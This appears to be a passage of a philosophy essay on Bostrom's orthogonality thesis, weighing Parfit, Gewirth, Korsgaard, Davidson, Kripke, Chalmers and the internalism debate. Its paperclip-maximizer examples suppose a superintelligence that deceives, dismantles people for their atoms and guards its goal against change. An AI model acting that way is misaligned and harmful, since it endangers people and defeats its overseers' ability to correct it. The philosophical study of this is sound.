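Parfit gives more detail about his hedonist, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man's indifference is a bare fact about him and doesn't come from a mistaken belief, such as that pain hurts less on Tuesdays. Parfit concludes that he is irrational, because the fact that agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it to a mild pain on Wednesday. This is the opposite of Hume's conclusion, but it supports the agent's coherence equally well, because we have to understand exactly what the man wants before we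 can agree that it is irrational.

The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post on that paper, shows that the story can describe at least three different people.

On one reading of Parfit's example, a man is indifferent to what will happen to him on a Tuesday only until that day begins. When Monday ends he starts to care, and he bitterly regrets booking an agonizing operation for Tuesday. This reading fits Parfit's wording best, since Parfit writes that during each Tuesday the man cares in the normal way about what is happening to him.

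Another man, whom Street calls Indy, stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street argues that he isn't obviously irrational once we imagine him vividly, because he can meet the pain calmly, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals. The post objects that the pain is then no longer the same. If you locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. His preference may reflect how pain feels to him on different days, in which case he has the ordinary wish to avoid suffering.

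In the post's own version, Indy has the same psychology every day and cares about Tuesdays as such. If he mistakenly thinks on a Tuesday that it is Wednesday, pain feels as bad as ever. He has to choose between intense suffering on a Tuesday, from a machine that may also convince him that it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on an actual Wednesday. If he is truly indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, he has to choose the Tuesday, but then he no longer seems reasonable.

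The post concludes that real Future-Tuesday-Indifference is as irrational as ever. But an agent can be irrational without being contradictory, and the post's more precise description strengthens the case that such a man is coherent.

### Does indifference to Tuesdays spoil his planning?

One reply to Bostrom is that whether Parfit's man can plan flawlessly depends on his goal. If he wanted to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, he would be a terrible planner, because he would choose agony on Tuesdays to avoid mild aches on other days. His indifference to pain on future Tuesdays would then rule out high intelligence for at least some goals.

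A man who wants as little suffering as possible over his whole life would care about suffering on Tuesdays. If we add that he doesn't care about it, we give him two conflicting goals, which doesn't show that either goal conflicts with intelligence. The orthogonality thesis allows each goal to belong to a different agent. A man who doesn't care about suffering on Tuesdays could still count Tuesdays like any other day if a hospital hired him to minimize its patients' lifetime suffering. Failing to understand that pain happens on Tuesdays would damage his planning for many goals, but not caring about it needn't.

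The reply works better against the man who starts caring at midnight. Suppose that on Monday someone offers him ten units of pain on Tuesday or one unit on Wednesday. He doesn't yet care about Tuesday's pain, so he takes the ten. On Tuesday he does care, so he swaps the ten for one unit on Wednesday and half a unit on Thursday. He ends up with one and a half units when he could have had one, which is worse by the standards he holds on either day.

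A good planner would foresee this. On Monday he would either take the single unit on Wednesday or find a way to stop himself from accepting the swap. His changing concerns make his planning problem harder, much as if an opponent took over his body once a week, but he can still be good at solving it. However, he has no single final goal that lasts from Monday to Tuesday, so he is a poor example of a lasting pairing of intelligence with a final goal.

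### The coherent Caligula

Another of these characters is the ideally coherent Caligula, whom the philosopher Allan Gibbard invented and Street later discussed. This Caligula wants other people to suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs about torture, his values are consistent with each other, and he makes no mistakes in pursuing them.

Street is a Humean constructivist. She thinks that what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own values, and that merely valuing things doesn't commit anyone to a particular morality. She accepts that this Caligula would have conclusive reason to torture people for fun. Many philosophers think this is a good reason to reject her theory. The objection works only if we can make sense of Caligula, so her critics tend to assume that he is coherent too.

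"Coherent" has two meanings here. When Gibbard and Street call Caligula coherent, they mean that his values fit together. Bostrom's thesis requires only that the description of an agent be consistent, and we can consistently describe an agent whose values conflict. Millions of people, for example, want both to lose weight and to eat more cake. So even proving that an agent's values are inconsistent wouldn't show that the agent is impossible. We would also have to show that an agent with such values can't be highly intelligent.

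### Goals that seem to rule out intelligence

One goal that Armstrong excludes from the thesis is that of an agent that wants to prove "the Gödel statement" for the being it would be if it were more intelligent. Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent system of rules that can handle basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that the system can't prove. If we treat a mind as such a system, its Gödel statement is a true statement that it can't prove. If the smarter version can prove everything the present agent can, then the present agent can't prove the smarter version's Gödel statement either. Becoming smarter wouldn't help, because the agent's goal would then refer to a still smarter being with a new Gödel statement.

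It's less clear that this agent is impossible. Armstrong says that an intelligence can have a logically impossible goal, such as disproving modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q". It would soon realize that it was trying to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. An agent can likewise spend its life trying to prove a statement that it can't prove. In the Gödel case, the goal changes whenever the agent's intelligence changes. This is a problem for the idea that intelligence can vary while the goal stays exactly the same, but less of a problem for the claim that an agent at each level of intelligence could have such a goal.

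Goals about the agent's own intelligence cause a different problem. They can be indirect, such as wanting to impress people who want you to be much less efficient. Armstrong doubts that an agent with such a goal would stay intelligent for long, and he finds it hard to see how it could have become intelligent. But even an agent that has such a goal and stays intelligent involves no contradiction unless it can change itself. A highly intelligent machine that wanted to be stupid but couldn't alter its own program might stay intelligent forever without getting what it wanted.

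The goals that Armstrong excludes as too complex aren't contradictory in themselves either. An agent that had to stop for twenty years whenever it consulted its goal would achieve little on a human timescale, but its description contains no contradiction. A mind the size of a solar system could store even his goal that fills five planets, and the meaning of "mind" doesn't rule out one that big. A contradiction appears only when the description also limits the agent's memory. If having a goal requires storing it, then an agent that has a goal but no room to store it is as incoherent as a married bachelor.

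A clearer case of contradiction is an agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips but who wants them solely to please its owner. By definition, an agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, so no agent can fit this description at any level of intelligence.

The standard paperclip maximizer has none of these defects. Its goal is short, doesn't refer to its own intelligence, and doesn't require anything impossible. On the thin definition of intelligence, it is coherent as far as anyone can tell, and its behavior has been described in fair detail. However, some philosophers think that any agent, simply by being an agent, has commitments that this description leaves out.

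### Gewirth on what every agent must accept

Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of every other agent. Armstrong mentions that A. Kornai has taken this argument as a starting point for thinking about the morality of AI. It goes roughly as follows, from the agent's own point of view:

1. I act for purposes that I regard as good.
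2. I can't act successfully for any purpose without freedom and well-being.
3. So I must claim a right to freedom and well-being.
4. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
5. So every other agent with purposes has the same right.

If this argument works, a paperclip maximizer that dismantles people for their atoms contradicts itself, because it claims a right for itself and denies it to others who have the same claim.

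A paperclip maximizer could accept the first two steps, reading "good" as "leads to more paperclips" and "well-being" as working hardware, but reject the third. Claiming a right means saying that others ought not to interfere, which is more than wanting them not to. A chess player wants to keep her queen and plans carefully to do so, but she doesn't think her opponent does anything wrong by taking it. The maximizer could view anyone who interferes with it in the same way.

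Gewirth argues that an agent who doesn't claim a right to its freedom has to accept that others are permitted to take that freedom away, and that it can't accept this while regarding its freedom as necessary. But accepting that others are permitted to do something is different from being willing to let them do it. A chess player accepts that the rules permit her opponent to take her queen, and she still tries to prevent it.

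Even if Gewirth's argument worked, it would show that the maximizer holds inconsistent views, and we can coherently describe an agent with inconsistent views. His defenders would have to add that a superintelligence would notice the inconsistency and remove it. That seems reasonable, but the superintelligence could do so by giving up its own claim to a right.

### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

Christine Korsgaard starts from the need for reasons instead of the need for freedom. As Baker sets out her argument, a person needs to see themselves as something, such as a parent or a citizen, to have any reason to act or even to live. Most people find having no reasons unacceptable, because human beings by nature reflect on what they do and demand a justification for it. They thereby treat their own reflective humanity as something that matters. Korsgaard then argues that valuing humanity in yourself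 rationally requires valuing it in others, and that moral obligations follow.

How widely Korsgaard's argument applies depends on where the demand for reasons comes from. If it comes from human nature, the argument concerns human beings, and an artificial agent might never feel the need for a justification. It might constantly reflect on whether its plans would produce the most paperclips without ever asking why paperclips matter. The argument would then not apply to the maximizer.

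If the demand for reasons is instead part of what it is to be an agent, then something that never makes the demand isn't an agent. David Enoch answers arguments of this kind by imagining someone who is happy to be a "shmagent", a being just like an agent except that it lacks the commitment that agency supposedly requires. A paperclip maximizer that was only a shmagent would still buy the same wire and build the same factories. As with the thick definition of intelligence, the argument would change only what we call the machine.

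Korsgaard could still show that the machine is incoherent by showing that nothing can plan well over long periods without demanding reasons in her sense. Planning does involve a kind of reflection, since a good planner has to compare options and correct its mistakes. But checking whether a plan serves a goal is different from asking whether the goal deserves to be served, and her argument would have to show that planning requires the second.

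### Davidson on making sense of others

Donald Davidson's challenge starts from how we know what anyone wants. In *Mental Events* (1970) he argued that we can make sense of a person's beliefs and desires only by finding that person largely consistent, largely right about the world, and a "lover of the good", all judged by our own standards.

Davidson argued that beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in combination. A woman who walks to the kitchen and drinks a glass of water was probably thirsty, but she might have wanted to make paperclips and believed that drinking water makes them. Unless we assume that she is mostly reasonable, her behaviour fits any desire, as long as we also give her a suitably strange belief. Davidson thought that being interpretable as a mostly reasonable creature is part of what it takes to have beliefs and desires, and that there is no further hidden fact about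 which interpretation is correct.

This is a problem for an agent that is strange in every respect, but the paperclip maximizer is strange in only one. It has accurate beliefs about metal, money and people. Like us, it prefers working machines to broken ones and knowledge to ignorance. Davidson's own method would even help us discover its goal. It makes far more sense to suppose that the machine knows what it is doing and wants paperclips than that it loves humanity and thinks dismantling people makes them happy, because the second interpretation gives a superintelligence an absurd belief.

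Davidson might answer that a creature must share some of our ends, as well as our beliefs and our preferences about means, to have goals or desires in the full sense. Nobody has said exactly how much overlap this would take, but a creature with a single alien goal, such as the paperclip maximizer, would share none of our ends, so on this view it wouldn't qualify.

In reply to a worry about whether beliefs can motivate by themselves, Bostrom says that an artificial system might be so alien that it has no clear counterpart of human beliefs and desires. He suggests calling it an "optimization process", and he thinks the thesis could still hold if people could build such a system to pursue any given goal. If one were built to make paperclips, it would be wrong by Davidson's standards to say that it *wants* them. But it would still turn the world into paperclips from almost any starting position,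 which is all that Armstrong's definition of a goal requires.

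## When coherence supports metaphysical possibility

A coherent description can still describe something metaphysically impossible, as "water without hydrogen" does. So even if an agent's description contains no contradiction, we need a further premise to conclude that the agent is metaphysically possible.

Steffensen (2015), in *Conceivability and the Epistemology of Modality*, gives a simple argument that a blue swan is possible because someone conceives of one and whatever is conceivable is possible. The second premise is a bridging principle, because it connects what we can conceive with what could have been. Nobody has proved or disproved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so the conjecture and its denial are both conceivable at first sight, though one of them is impossible. A careful version of the principle therefore covers only ideal conceivability.

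With the careful version, the argument for the metaphysical reading of the orthogonality thesis goes like this:

1. For almost every intelligence level and final goal, it is ideally conceivable that some agent has both.
2. Whatever is ideally conceivable is metaphysically possible.
3. So for almost every intelligence level and final goal, it is metaphysically possible that some agent has both.

The argument works pair by pair, so a convincing story about the paperclip maximizer supports only one case of its conclusion.

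Steffensen distinguishes two ways of attacking arguments like this. A critic can offer counterexamples to the bridging principle, or can doubt that we have really conceived of the thing. In his example, Thomas imagines his sister dunking a swan in a can of blue paint and concludes that blue swans are possible. He is right if a painted swan counts as a blue swan. If he meant a swan with naturally blue feathers, he has not imagined what he claims is possible.

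### Kripke's challenge

The best-known counterexamples to the bridging principle come from Kripke. Reasoning alone could never rule out that water contains no hydrogen, so "water is not H2O" is ideally conceivable. But if Kripke is right that water is necessarily H2O, the statement is metaphysically impossible, and the bridging principle is false as it stands.

Kripke also explained why water without hydrogen seems possible. Wright (2018), in *Counter-Conceivability Again*, puts the explanation in terms of an "epistemic counterpart" of water, something that looks, tastes and flows exactly like water but may be a different substance. When we think we are imagining water without hydrogen, we are imagining a counterpart that contains no hydrogen. That scene is possible, but we are wrong to describe the substance in it as water.

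A critic of orthogonality could say the same about the paperclip maximizer. Perhaps we are only imagining something that does everything an agent with a goal would do but lacks the hidden nature that real goals have.

### Chalmers's two ways of evaluating a description

Chalmers answers Kripke's challenge in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* by distinguishing two questions about an imagined world. One example is a world whose lakes and rivers hold a liquid that philosophers usually call XYZ, which looks and tastes like water but has a different composition.

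We can treat this world as a hypothesis about our own. Suppose XYZ has filled our lakes all along and the chemists were wrong. Then we should conclude that water is XYZ, so "water is not H2O" is true of this world when we consider it as actual.

We can also consider the same world as counterfactual, that is, as an alternative to our own. We keep the fact that our lakes contain H2O, and ask how things would have been if lakes had contained XYZ instead. Since "water" names the stuff actually in our lakes, those lakes would have contained no water, and "water is not H2O" is false of that world.

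In Chalmers's terms, a statement is primarily possible if it is true of some world considered as actual, and secondarily possible if it is true of some world considered as counterfactual. Ordinary metaphysical possibility is secondary possibility, since it concerns how things could have been. "Water is not H2O" is primarily but not secondarily possible.

Chalmers argues that all of Kripke's standard examples have this structure. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star. Both are the planet Venus, so Hesperus could not have been a different thing from Phosphorus. But in some possible world two different bodies appear in the evening and morning skies, and if our world turned out to be like that, Hesperus would not be Phosphorus. Similarly, heat is the motion of molecules, but in some possible world something else causes the sensations we get from hot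 things.

He therefore revises the bridging principle to claim that whatever is ideally conceivable is *primarily* possible. Kripke's examples are all primarily possible, so they don't refute the revised principle. But it no longer leads to metaphysical possibility by itself. It does so only when a description gives the same result whichever way we consider a world. For the paperclip maximizer, the argument becomes:

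1. It is ideally conceivable that some superintelligent agent has making paperclips as its only final goal.
2. Whatever is ideally conceivable is primarily possible.
3. "Superintelligent", "final goal" and "paperclip" apply to the same things in a world whether we consider that world as actual or as counterfactual.
4. So it is metaphysically possible that some superintelligent agent has making paperclips as its only final goal.

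By the revised principle, some world, considered as actual, contains a paperclip maximizer. The term "paperclip maximizer" applies to the same things whether we consider that world as actual or as counterfactual, so the world also contains a paperclip maximizer when considered as counterfactual, as metaphysical possibility requires.

### Does a goal have a hidden nature?

The claim about the three words distinguishes the paperclip maximizer from water without hydrogen. Unlike water, clocks are defined by what they do. Sundials, pendulum clocks and atomic clocks have very little in common inside, and if explorers found a device that told the time by some unknown process, it would be a clock. Nobody could discover that it was only a counterpart, because a clock is whatever tells the time. So "clock" applies to the same things whichever way we consider a world.

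"Intelligence" in Bostrom's sense works in the same way, since anything that predicts and plans superbly is superintelligent, whatever it consists of. So does "final goal", if having a final goal means steering towards an outcome from many starting points and giving up everything else for it. A paperclip is a bent piece of wire that holds papers together, and it would still be a paperclip if it were made of a metal unknown to our chemists. With these definitions, the description seems to leave no hidden essence to discover, and Kripke's challenge fails.

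This makes the argument easier than Chalmers's argument about consciousness. He argues that if a world physically identical to ours could contain no conscious beings, then the physical facts don't fix all the facts. But he thinks that physical words such as "mass" are plausibly like "water". We identify mass by its role, such as resisting acceleration, but "mass" then names whichever property plays that role in our world, and another property could play it in a different world. An imagined world might therefore have the same physical structure as ours without the same underlying properties. So he concludes only that either materialism is false or consciousness depends on the hidden inner nature of physical properties. A defender of orthogonality can ignore this difficulty, since a paperclip maximizer doesn't need to have the same underlying properties as anything in our world.

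Defining a thing by what it does doesn't guarantee that it is possible, though. A program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever is defined only by what it does, and it sounds like ordinary software, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist. Careful reasoning shows that it would involve a contradiction, so it was never ideally conceivable. If there is a similar contradiction in the paperclip maximizer, it undermines the claim that the maximizer is ideally conceivable, and the distinction between considering worlds as actual and as counterfactual doesn't help.

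Someone could also use "intelligence" as Kripke thinks we use "water". A neuroscientist might use it to mean whatever process in the human brain explains our success at solving problems. We could then discover that intelligence is a particular kind of electrochemical activity, in which case a silicon planner would have only a counterpart of it. Bostrom doesn't use the word that way, and the silicon planner would be just as good at planning whichever way we used the word.

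### Accounts of mind that reopen the gap

A goal is harder to define by what a system does, because many philosophers think that wanting something involves more than steering towards it. Wright thinks that conceiving of something is good evidence for its possibility only when our concepts are adequate to its nature. If wanting has a nature that our behavioral definition omits, imagining the paperclip maximizer may be weak evidence that anything could really want only paperclips.

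Consciousness is the most familiar candidate for a hidden part of the nature of goals. Suppose we discovered that having a final goal consists partly in feeling that something matters, as we discovered that water is H2O. An unconscious paperclip machine would then have only something that resembles a goal. But a defender of orthogonality can change the example to a conscious being that feels about paperclips as parents feel about their children.

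Kripke would have found the new example harder to explain away. He argued that anything that feels like pain is pain, so when we imagine pain we can't be imagining something that only resembles it. If felt desire is similar, then whatever feels just like caring about paperclips *is* caring about paperclips. Wright is less confident about this argument. Physicalists think pain is a physical state, so they will deny that our ordinary concept of pain, which comes from how pain feels, captures its nature. They could say the same about the feeling of wanting something.

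Other accounts tie goals to biology. John Searle argued in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) that running the right program isn't enough to have thoughts, which depend on the causal powers of brains much as producing milk depends on biochemistry. On his view, a silicon machine could have goals only if it reproduced those powers as well as the behavior.

On a third group of accounts, what a mental state is about depends on its history. For Ruth Millikan, the relevant history is what past states of that kind did that led to their being reproduced. Davidson imagined lightning destroying him in a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranging a dead tree into an exact replica of his body. The replica walks home and appears to recognize his friends, but Davidson held that it would have no thoughts, because it has never seen them or learned a word. On a view like this, a paperclip maximizer that came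 together by chance would have no goal. One that people trained to make paperclips might have a goal, if training counts as the right kind of history.

All of these views allow that a coherent scenario could turn out to be metaphysically impossible, as in Kripke's examples, but none of them gives a reason to think this is true of wanting paperclips in particular. If silicon can't want paperclips, it can't want to cure cancer either. To refute the metaphysical reading, a critic would have to show that high intelligence excludes most goals even in conscious, living creatures with the right ancestry.

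The historical accounts may narrow the thesis more. Suppose that a goal has to concern something that affected the agent's ancestors or its training. Events in galaxies that no signal from here can ever reach have never affected our ancestors, so goals about them might be impossible. But humans do seem able to care about such events, presumably by combining concepts they acquired from things nearby, and it is unclear how many goals would still be impossible if agents can combine concepts in this way.

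### Necessities that Chalmers's answer doesn't cover

Chalmers's revised principle would also be false if some truth held in every possible world, considered as actual or as counterfactual, even though no amount of reasoning could establish it. Philosophers call such truths strong necessities. When we imagine that water is not H2O, we can be understood as imagining a possible world and misdescribing it, but if we imagined that a strong necessity was false, no possible world would match what we imagined, even under a wrong description.

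Chalmers finds strong necessities problematic and knows of no clear example of one. Kallestrup (2006) replies that anyone who accepts the assumptions about meaning behind Chalmers's own argument has reason to believe in strong necessities in microphysics. Kallestrup also argues that there is a general case for them outside the debate about consciousness.

The most relevant views here hold that the laws of nature are metaphysically necessary. If every possible world has exactly our laws, a signal faster than light is ideally conceivable but not even primarily possible, so Chalmers's principle is false. Chalmers notes that someone who holds a weaker version can accept his principle and say that the imagined world contains different properties that only resemble ours. This is no problem for the possibility of an agent that could be made of anything.

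Allen and Cumpa raise a different objection in *The Necessity of Conceivability*. They point out that Chalmers assumes properties have their causal powers contingently, so that the same property could have had different effects. But they argue that if conceivability is to be a reliable test of possibility for an ideal reasoner, it has to work as a matter of necessity, since otherwise the reasoner could conceive of something and still be wrong about its possibility. They think these two commitments conflict. Chalmers could perhaps reply that ideal conceivability is a matter of what follows from what, not a causal power of anybody's mind, but he would then have to explain how real thinkers have access to it.

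If there are strong necessities, one of them could in principle link intelligence to certain goals. But the existence of strong necessities in general doesn't show that this one exists. Nobody has proposed a strong necessity that rules out only paperclip maximizers, and one could equally say that a strong necessity might rule out a clock or bicycle that nobody has built yet.

### Trusting imagination far from home

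Even if the revised principle is true, some critics say that real people can't judge whether something is ideally conceivable, because they aren't ideal reasoners. Chalmers replies that we can be sure in some cases. We know that no amount of reasoning would make 0 = 1 conceivable, and that it is ideally conceivable that someone exists. The paperclip maximizer is a less certain case than these, but a more certain one than Goldbach's conjecture.

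Stephen Yablo's "Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?" (1993) gives an influential account of how such judgments go wrong. Yablo thinks conceivability is our best evidence for possibility, but fallible. When something impossible seems possible to someone, they typically either don't know the fact that makes it impossible or don't see its bearing. Early astronomers could imagine the evening star exploding while the morning star survived, because they didn't know that the two were one planet. On this account, a critic should say which fact the imaginer has overlooked. For the paperclip maximizer, the obvious candidates are facts about what wanting is.

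Mistaking a lookalike for the real thing is only one source of error. Wright can vividly imagine discovering that he came from another planet and that the people he calls his parents adopted him. If Kripke is right that people could not have had different biological origins, this is impossible. But Wright isn't imagining somebody who merely resembles him, since he doesn't identify himself by any surface features when he thinks "I". He suggests that we sometimes confuse imagining what it would be like to find out that a necessary truth was false with imagining a situation in which it is false. You could make the same mistake when you imagine yourself losing interest in everything but paperclips. Perhaps you could not have been like that, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that some agent could be.

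Peter van Inwagen has a broader doubt. According to Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri's *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, he accepts that we know many everyday possibilities, such as that a certain table could have been two feet to the left or that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. But he thinks we know very little about what is possible outside ordinary life. He compares judging possibility to judging distance by eye, which works for a house across a field but not for the Moon.

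One of van Inwagen's examples is a thick sheet of iron that is transparent to visible light. We can easily imagine a Nobel Prize winner holding up a clear lump at the ceremony, but this doesn't settle whether the lump is iron. To imagine transparent iron, he argues, we would have to imagine its structure in as much detail as physicists need when they explain superconductivity. He concludes that we can't tell whether transparent iron is possible.

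Many accounts of the paperclip maximizer resemble van Inwagen's Nobel ceremony. They describe the factories, the deception and the wire, but not how the machine works out its plans. Defining intelligence by what a system does doesn't answer van Inwagen, because he would ask how we know that any system could do those things.

One could object that this demand for detail would also undermine everyday claims, because nobody works out the position of every atom before deciding that a table could have been somewhere else. Van Inwagen could answer that we have seen many tables move but have never seen anything like transparent iron.

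His argument rests on the assumption that calling something possible means saying that it is true in some whole possible world, so we have to imagine such a world in enough detail. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri reply that it is far from obvious that there are any possible worlds, even if things could have been different. They think his argument fails, but they defend a weaker thesis that supports the same caution about method.

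If van Inwagen is even partly right, our confidence that a paperclip maximizer is possible should depend on how closely it resembles cases we know. Chess engines provide one fairly close case. Programmers have adapted strong engines to play antichess, in which the first player to lose all their pieces wins. The same kind of search that once protected the queen now tries to lose it, and does so extremely well. This shows that planning skill can survive a reversal of its goal, but we haven't seen that happen in a system that understands the whole world, knows that it has a goal and can rewrite itself. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that a paperclip-making superintelligence is possible, though the doubt is weaker than for transparent iron.

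### The 2 + 2 = 5 test

A popular argument for orthogonality is meant to avoid these difficulties by counting possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible specifications, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Human beings all have the same basic brain parts and occupy a tiny part of this space. Proponents conclude that a space this large surely contains a mind that wants only paperclips.

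Yudkowsky, who thinks this argument has some weight, also describes a good test for it. We replace the desire for paperclips with a belief in bad arithmetic and see whether the argument changes:

- Mind space is vast, so some possible mind wants only paperclips.
- Mind space is vast, so some possible mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5.

The two arguments have the same form. The conclusion about arithmetic may be true, since people often hold false mathematical beliefs. But the same reasoning implies that some possible *superintelligence* believes that 2 + 2 = 5, which looks wrong. An engineer who put two bolts with two more and expected five would keep ending up one bolt short. Anyone who accepted the rest of arithmetic could subtract 4 from both sides to get 0 = 1, and from that derive any answer to any sum. The engineer could avoid these problems by never using the belief, but then it is hard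 to see what makes it a belief about numbers.

The argument from the size of mind space fails because a large space needn't contain every combination of properties. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers, but none is odd. If wanting only paperclips were incompatible with high intelligence, no mind would combine them, however large the space. The size of mind space is still a useful reminder that a machine needn't resemble a person.

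One Humean argument fails the same test. The argument is that some process inside a mind produces its judgment that curing cancer is better than making paperclips, so nothing prevents a mind with a different process from preferring paperclips. But some process also produces the judgment that 2 + 2 = 4, and a mind with a different process could answer 5. The existence of a different process doesn't show that a mind with that process could be good at anything else.

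A better argument from Hume concerns where a goal enters an agent's reasoning. What will happen if the agent builds a factory, and how many paperclips will result, are questions of fact. The agent needs its goal only to rank the predicted outcomes, so replacing "most paperclips" with "most people cured" changes the ranking but none of the predictions. Arithmetic is different because nearly every prediction depends on it, so an error in arithmetic would spread through them. The argument therefore survives the test, unless there is some truth about what is good that an agent can't know without being moved by it. Whether there is such a truth is a dispute about moral truths.

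A critic may object that the goal affects more than the final ranking, because it also affects which experiments an agent runs and which questions it thinks about. An agent that cares only about paperclips might therefore neglect physics. But physics is useful for making paperclips, so a maximizer that understands this as well as we do will study physics for as long as that helps it make more, and it doesn't need to find physics interesting. There is no parallel argument that an agent with false beliefs about arithmetic can do science as well as anyone, since it would get the wrong results.

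The argument that an agent would protect its goal, because it judges any change by the goal it has now, also survives, but it doesn't extend to beliefs. A mind that believes the sky is green would expect to end up with a false belief if it came to believe the sky is blue. Still, accurate beliefs are usually useful whatever an agent's goal is, so it has reason to look at the sky and change its mind. No observation gives the maximizer a similar reason to stop wanting paperclips. This supports the claim that the goal would last, but doesn't show that a superintelligence could have the goal in the first place.

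The most direct argument gives a design for an agent with the goal left blank. Theorists have specified such agents mathematically, though the agents would need far more computing power than any real machine could have. The same formula works whether the goal is paperclips or human happiness. Nobody has a comparable design for an agent that is effective whatever it takes the sum of 2 and 2 to be. These specifications also partly meet van Inwagen's demand for detail, because they state how the agent chooses its actions instead of describing the factories that result. They make it much more likely that the paperclip maximizer is ideally conceivable. Whether it is also metaphysically possible then depends mainly on whether a goal is just what such a formula describes.

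## How to judge the objection from necessary moral truths

The argument that a goal only ranks outcomes assumes that an agent could learn any fact without its goal changing. Moral facts may be an exception. If no agent can understand that killing people is wrong without wanting, at least a little, not to kill them, then a superintelligence that understood this couldn't want only paperclips.

Dung traces this objection to Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*. Olle Häggström is the mathematician who helped write the paper about a paperclip maximizer that changes its own goals. Dung reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

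1. Realism: there are objective moral truths.
2. Knowledge: a superintelligence would know them.
3. Strong internalism: necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would necessarily be motivated to act morally.

The premises are fairly popular. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. On motivation, 41% favoured internalism and 45% externalism, the view that someone can make a sincere moral judgement without any motivation to act on it. The survey didn't ask about the knowledge premise, but few philosophers defend moral scepticism.

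But the objection depends on both realism and internalism, and Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists. If the same people answered both questions, the percentages imply that as few as 7% could hold both views.

Moral realism is hard to combine with internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate by themselves. Hume thought that a belief can't motivate anyone without a desire. If he and the internalists are both right, moral judgements aren't beliefs, and it becomes unclear how a superintelligence could *know* a moral truth. Philosophers have long used internalism in this way to argue against realism. Someone who wants to use internalism against the orthogonality thesis usually has to reject Hume's theory of motivation or find a way around it.

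### How much motivation the objection needs

Under strong internalism, a moral judgment guarantees only *some* motivation to act on it. Someone may judge that they ought to give more to charity, feel a slight pull, and buy a new phone instead. So the argument shows at most that a superintelligence would care a little about morality, which might not be enough to make it behave morally.

If every superintelligence had to care at least a little about morality, that would rule out any whose final goals leave morality out, including the paperclip maximizer as Bostrom describes it, which has only one basic goal. But it would allow a machine that gives up one paperclip in a trillion for the sake of morality, and we would be no safer with that machine than with the original.

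Häggström's later paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, uses a stronger version. It requires moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn, and that compel any such agent who knows them to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it.

The idea that moral knowledge compels action is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes how J. L. Mackie found it in Plato, who would trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power because knowing the Good would overrule their other inclinations. According to the encyclopedia, contemporary philosophers seem to agree that moral motivation doesn't ordinarily override everything else. So the 41% who favour internalism mostly don't believe what the stronger objection requires.

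Even the Tall Order might leave a superintelligence some choice of goals. Häggström points out that the true morality might rank some actions equally, in which case a perfectly moral machine could make paperclips where nobody had reason to object.

A moral superintelligence also needn't be good for us. Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A superintelligence that acted on this view might convert all available matter, including human beings, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. The objection could therefore refute the orthogonality thesis without showing that superintelligence is safe.

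### Which readings it would refute

Philosophers have mostly debated internalism as a claim about the concept of a moral judgement. If that claim is true, then "she judges that it's wrong but has no motivation at all to avoid it" contradicts itself, as "married bachelor" does. If reasoning alone can also establish the other premises, an amoral superintelligence would be incoherent too, and so impossible in all three senses.

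The proviso matters because an argument can't establish a contradiction if one of its premises is merely a fact about the world. Realism may meet it, since many realists think that we discover basic moral truths by reasoning, as we do in mathematics. The knowledge premise is more doubtful, because nothing in the meaning of "extremely good at predicting and planning" implies knowing what is right. Because how anyone discovers moral truths is still an open question, *Against Coercion* (2026) claims only that humans and AI have "a decent chance" of agreeing about values if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones.

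Internalism might instead be a metaphysical necessity that we can discover only by observation. Suppose psychologists found that a moral judgement is a kind of emotional response, as chemists found that water is H2O. Someone who made moral judgements without any motivation would then be as impossible as water without hydrogen. If the other premises were also necessary, the amoral superintelligence would be coherent but metaphysically impossible, and therefore physically impossible. Bostrom's thesis would still hold if read as a claim about logical possibility.

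If internalism is only a law of human psychology, it doesn't tell us anything about artificial minds, and all three readings survive.

Some versions of the objection are about probability, so they don't refute any of the readings. The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral, because more intelligent agents tend to have truer beliefs, including moral beliefs, and moral beliefs constrain final goals. The post accepts in a footnote that this doesn't work against the weak claim that some possible design optimizes for paperclips. It argues instead against Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts very little constraint on final goals, and a strong enough correlation between intelligence and moral goals would count against that claim.

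The evidence for such a correlation is thin. Dung recounts the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But many of those scientists were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, which gave them reasons to oppose Hitler that were unrelated to their intelligence. And even a few exceptions show that brilliant people can have bad politics.

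### Bostrom's replies

If Hume's theory of motivation is true, the objection fails, because a paperclip maximizer with no desire to be moral could learn every moral truth and keep maximizing paperclips. Bostrom accepts the support of Hume's theory but argues that his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, and he offers three ways this might happen.

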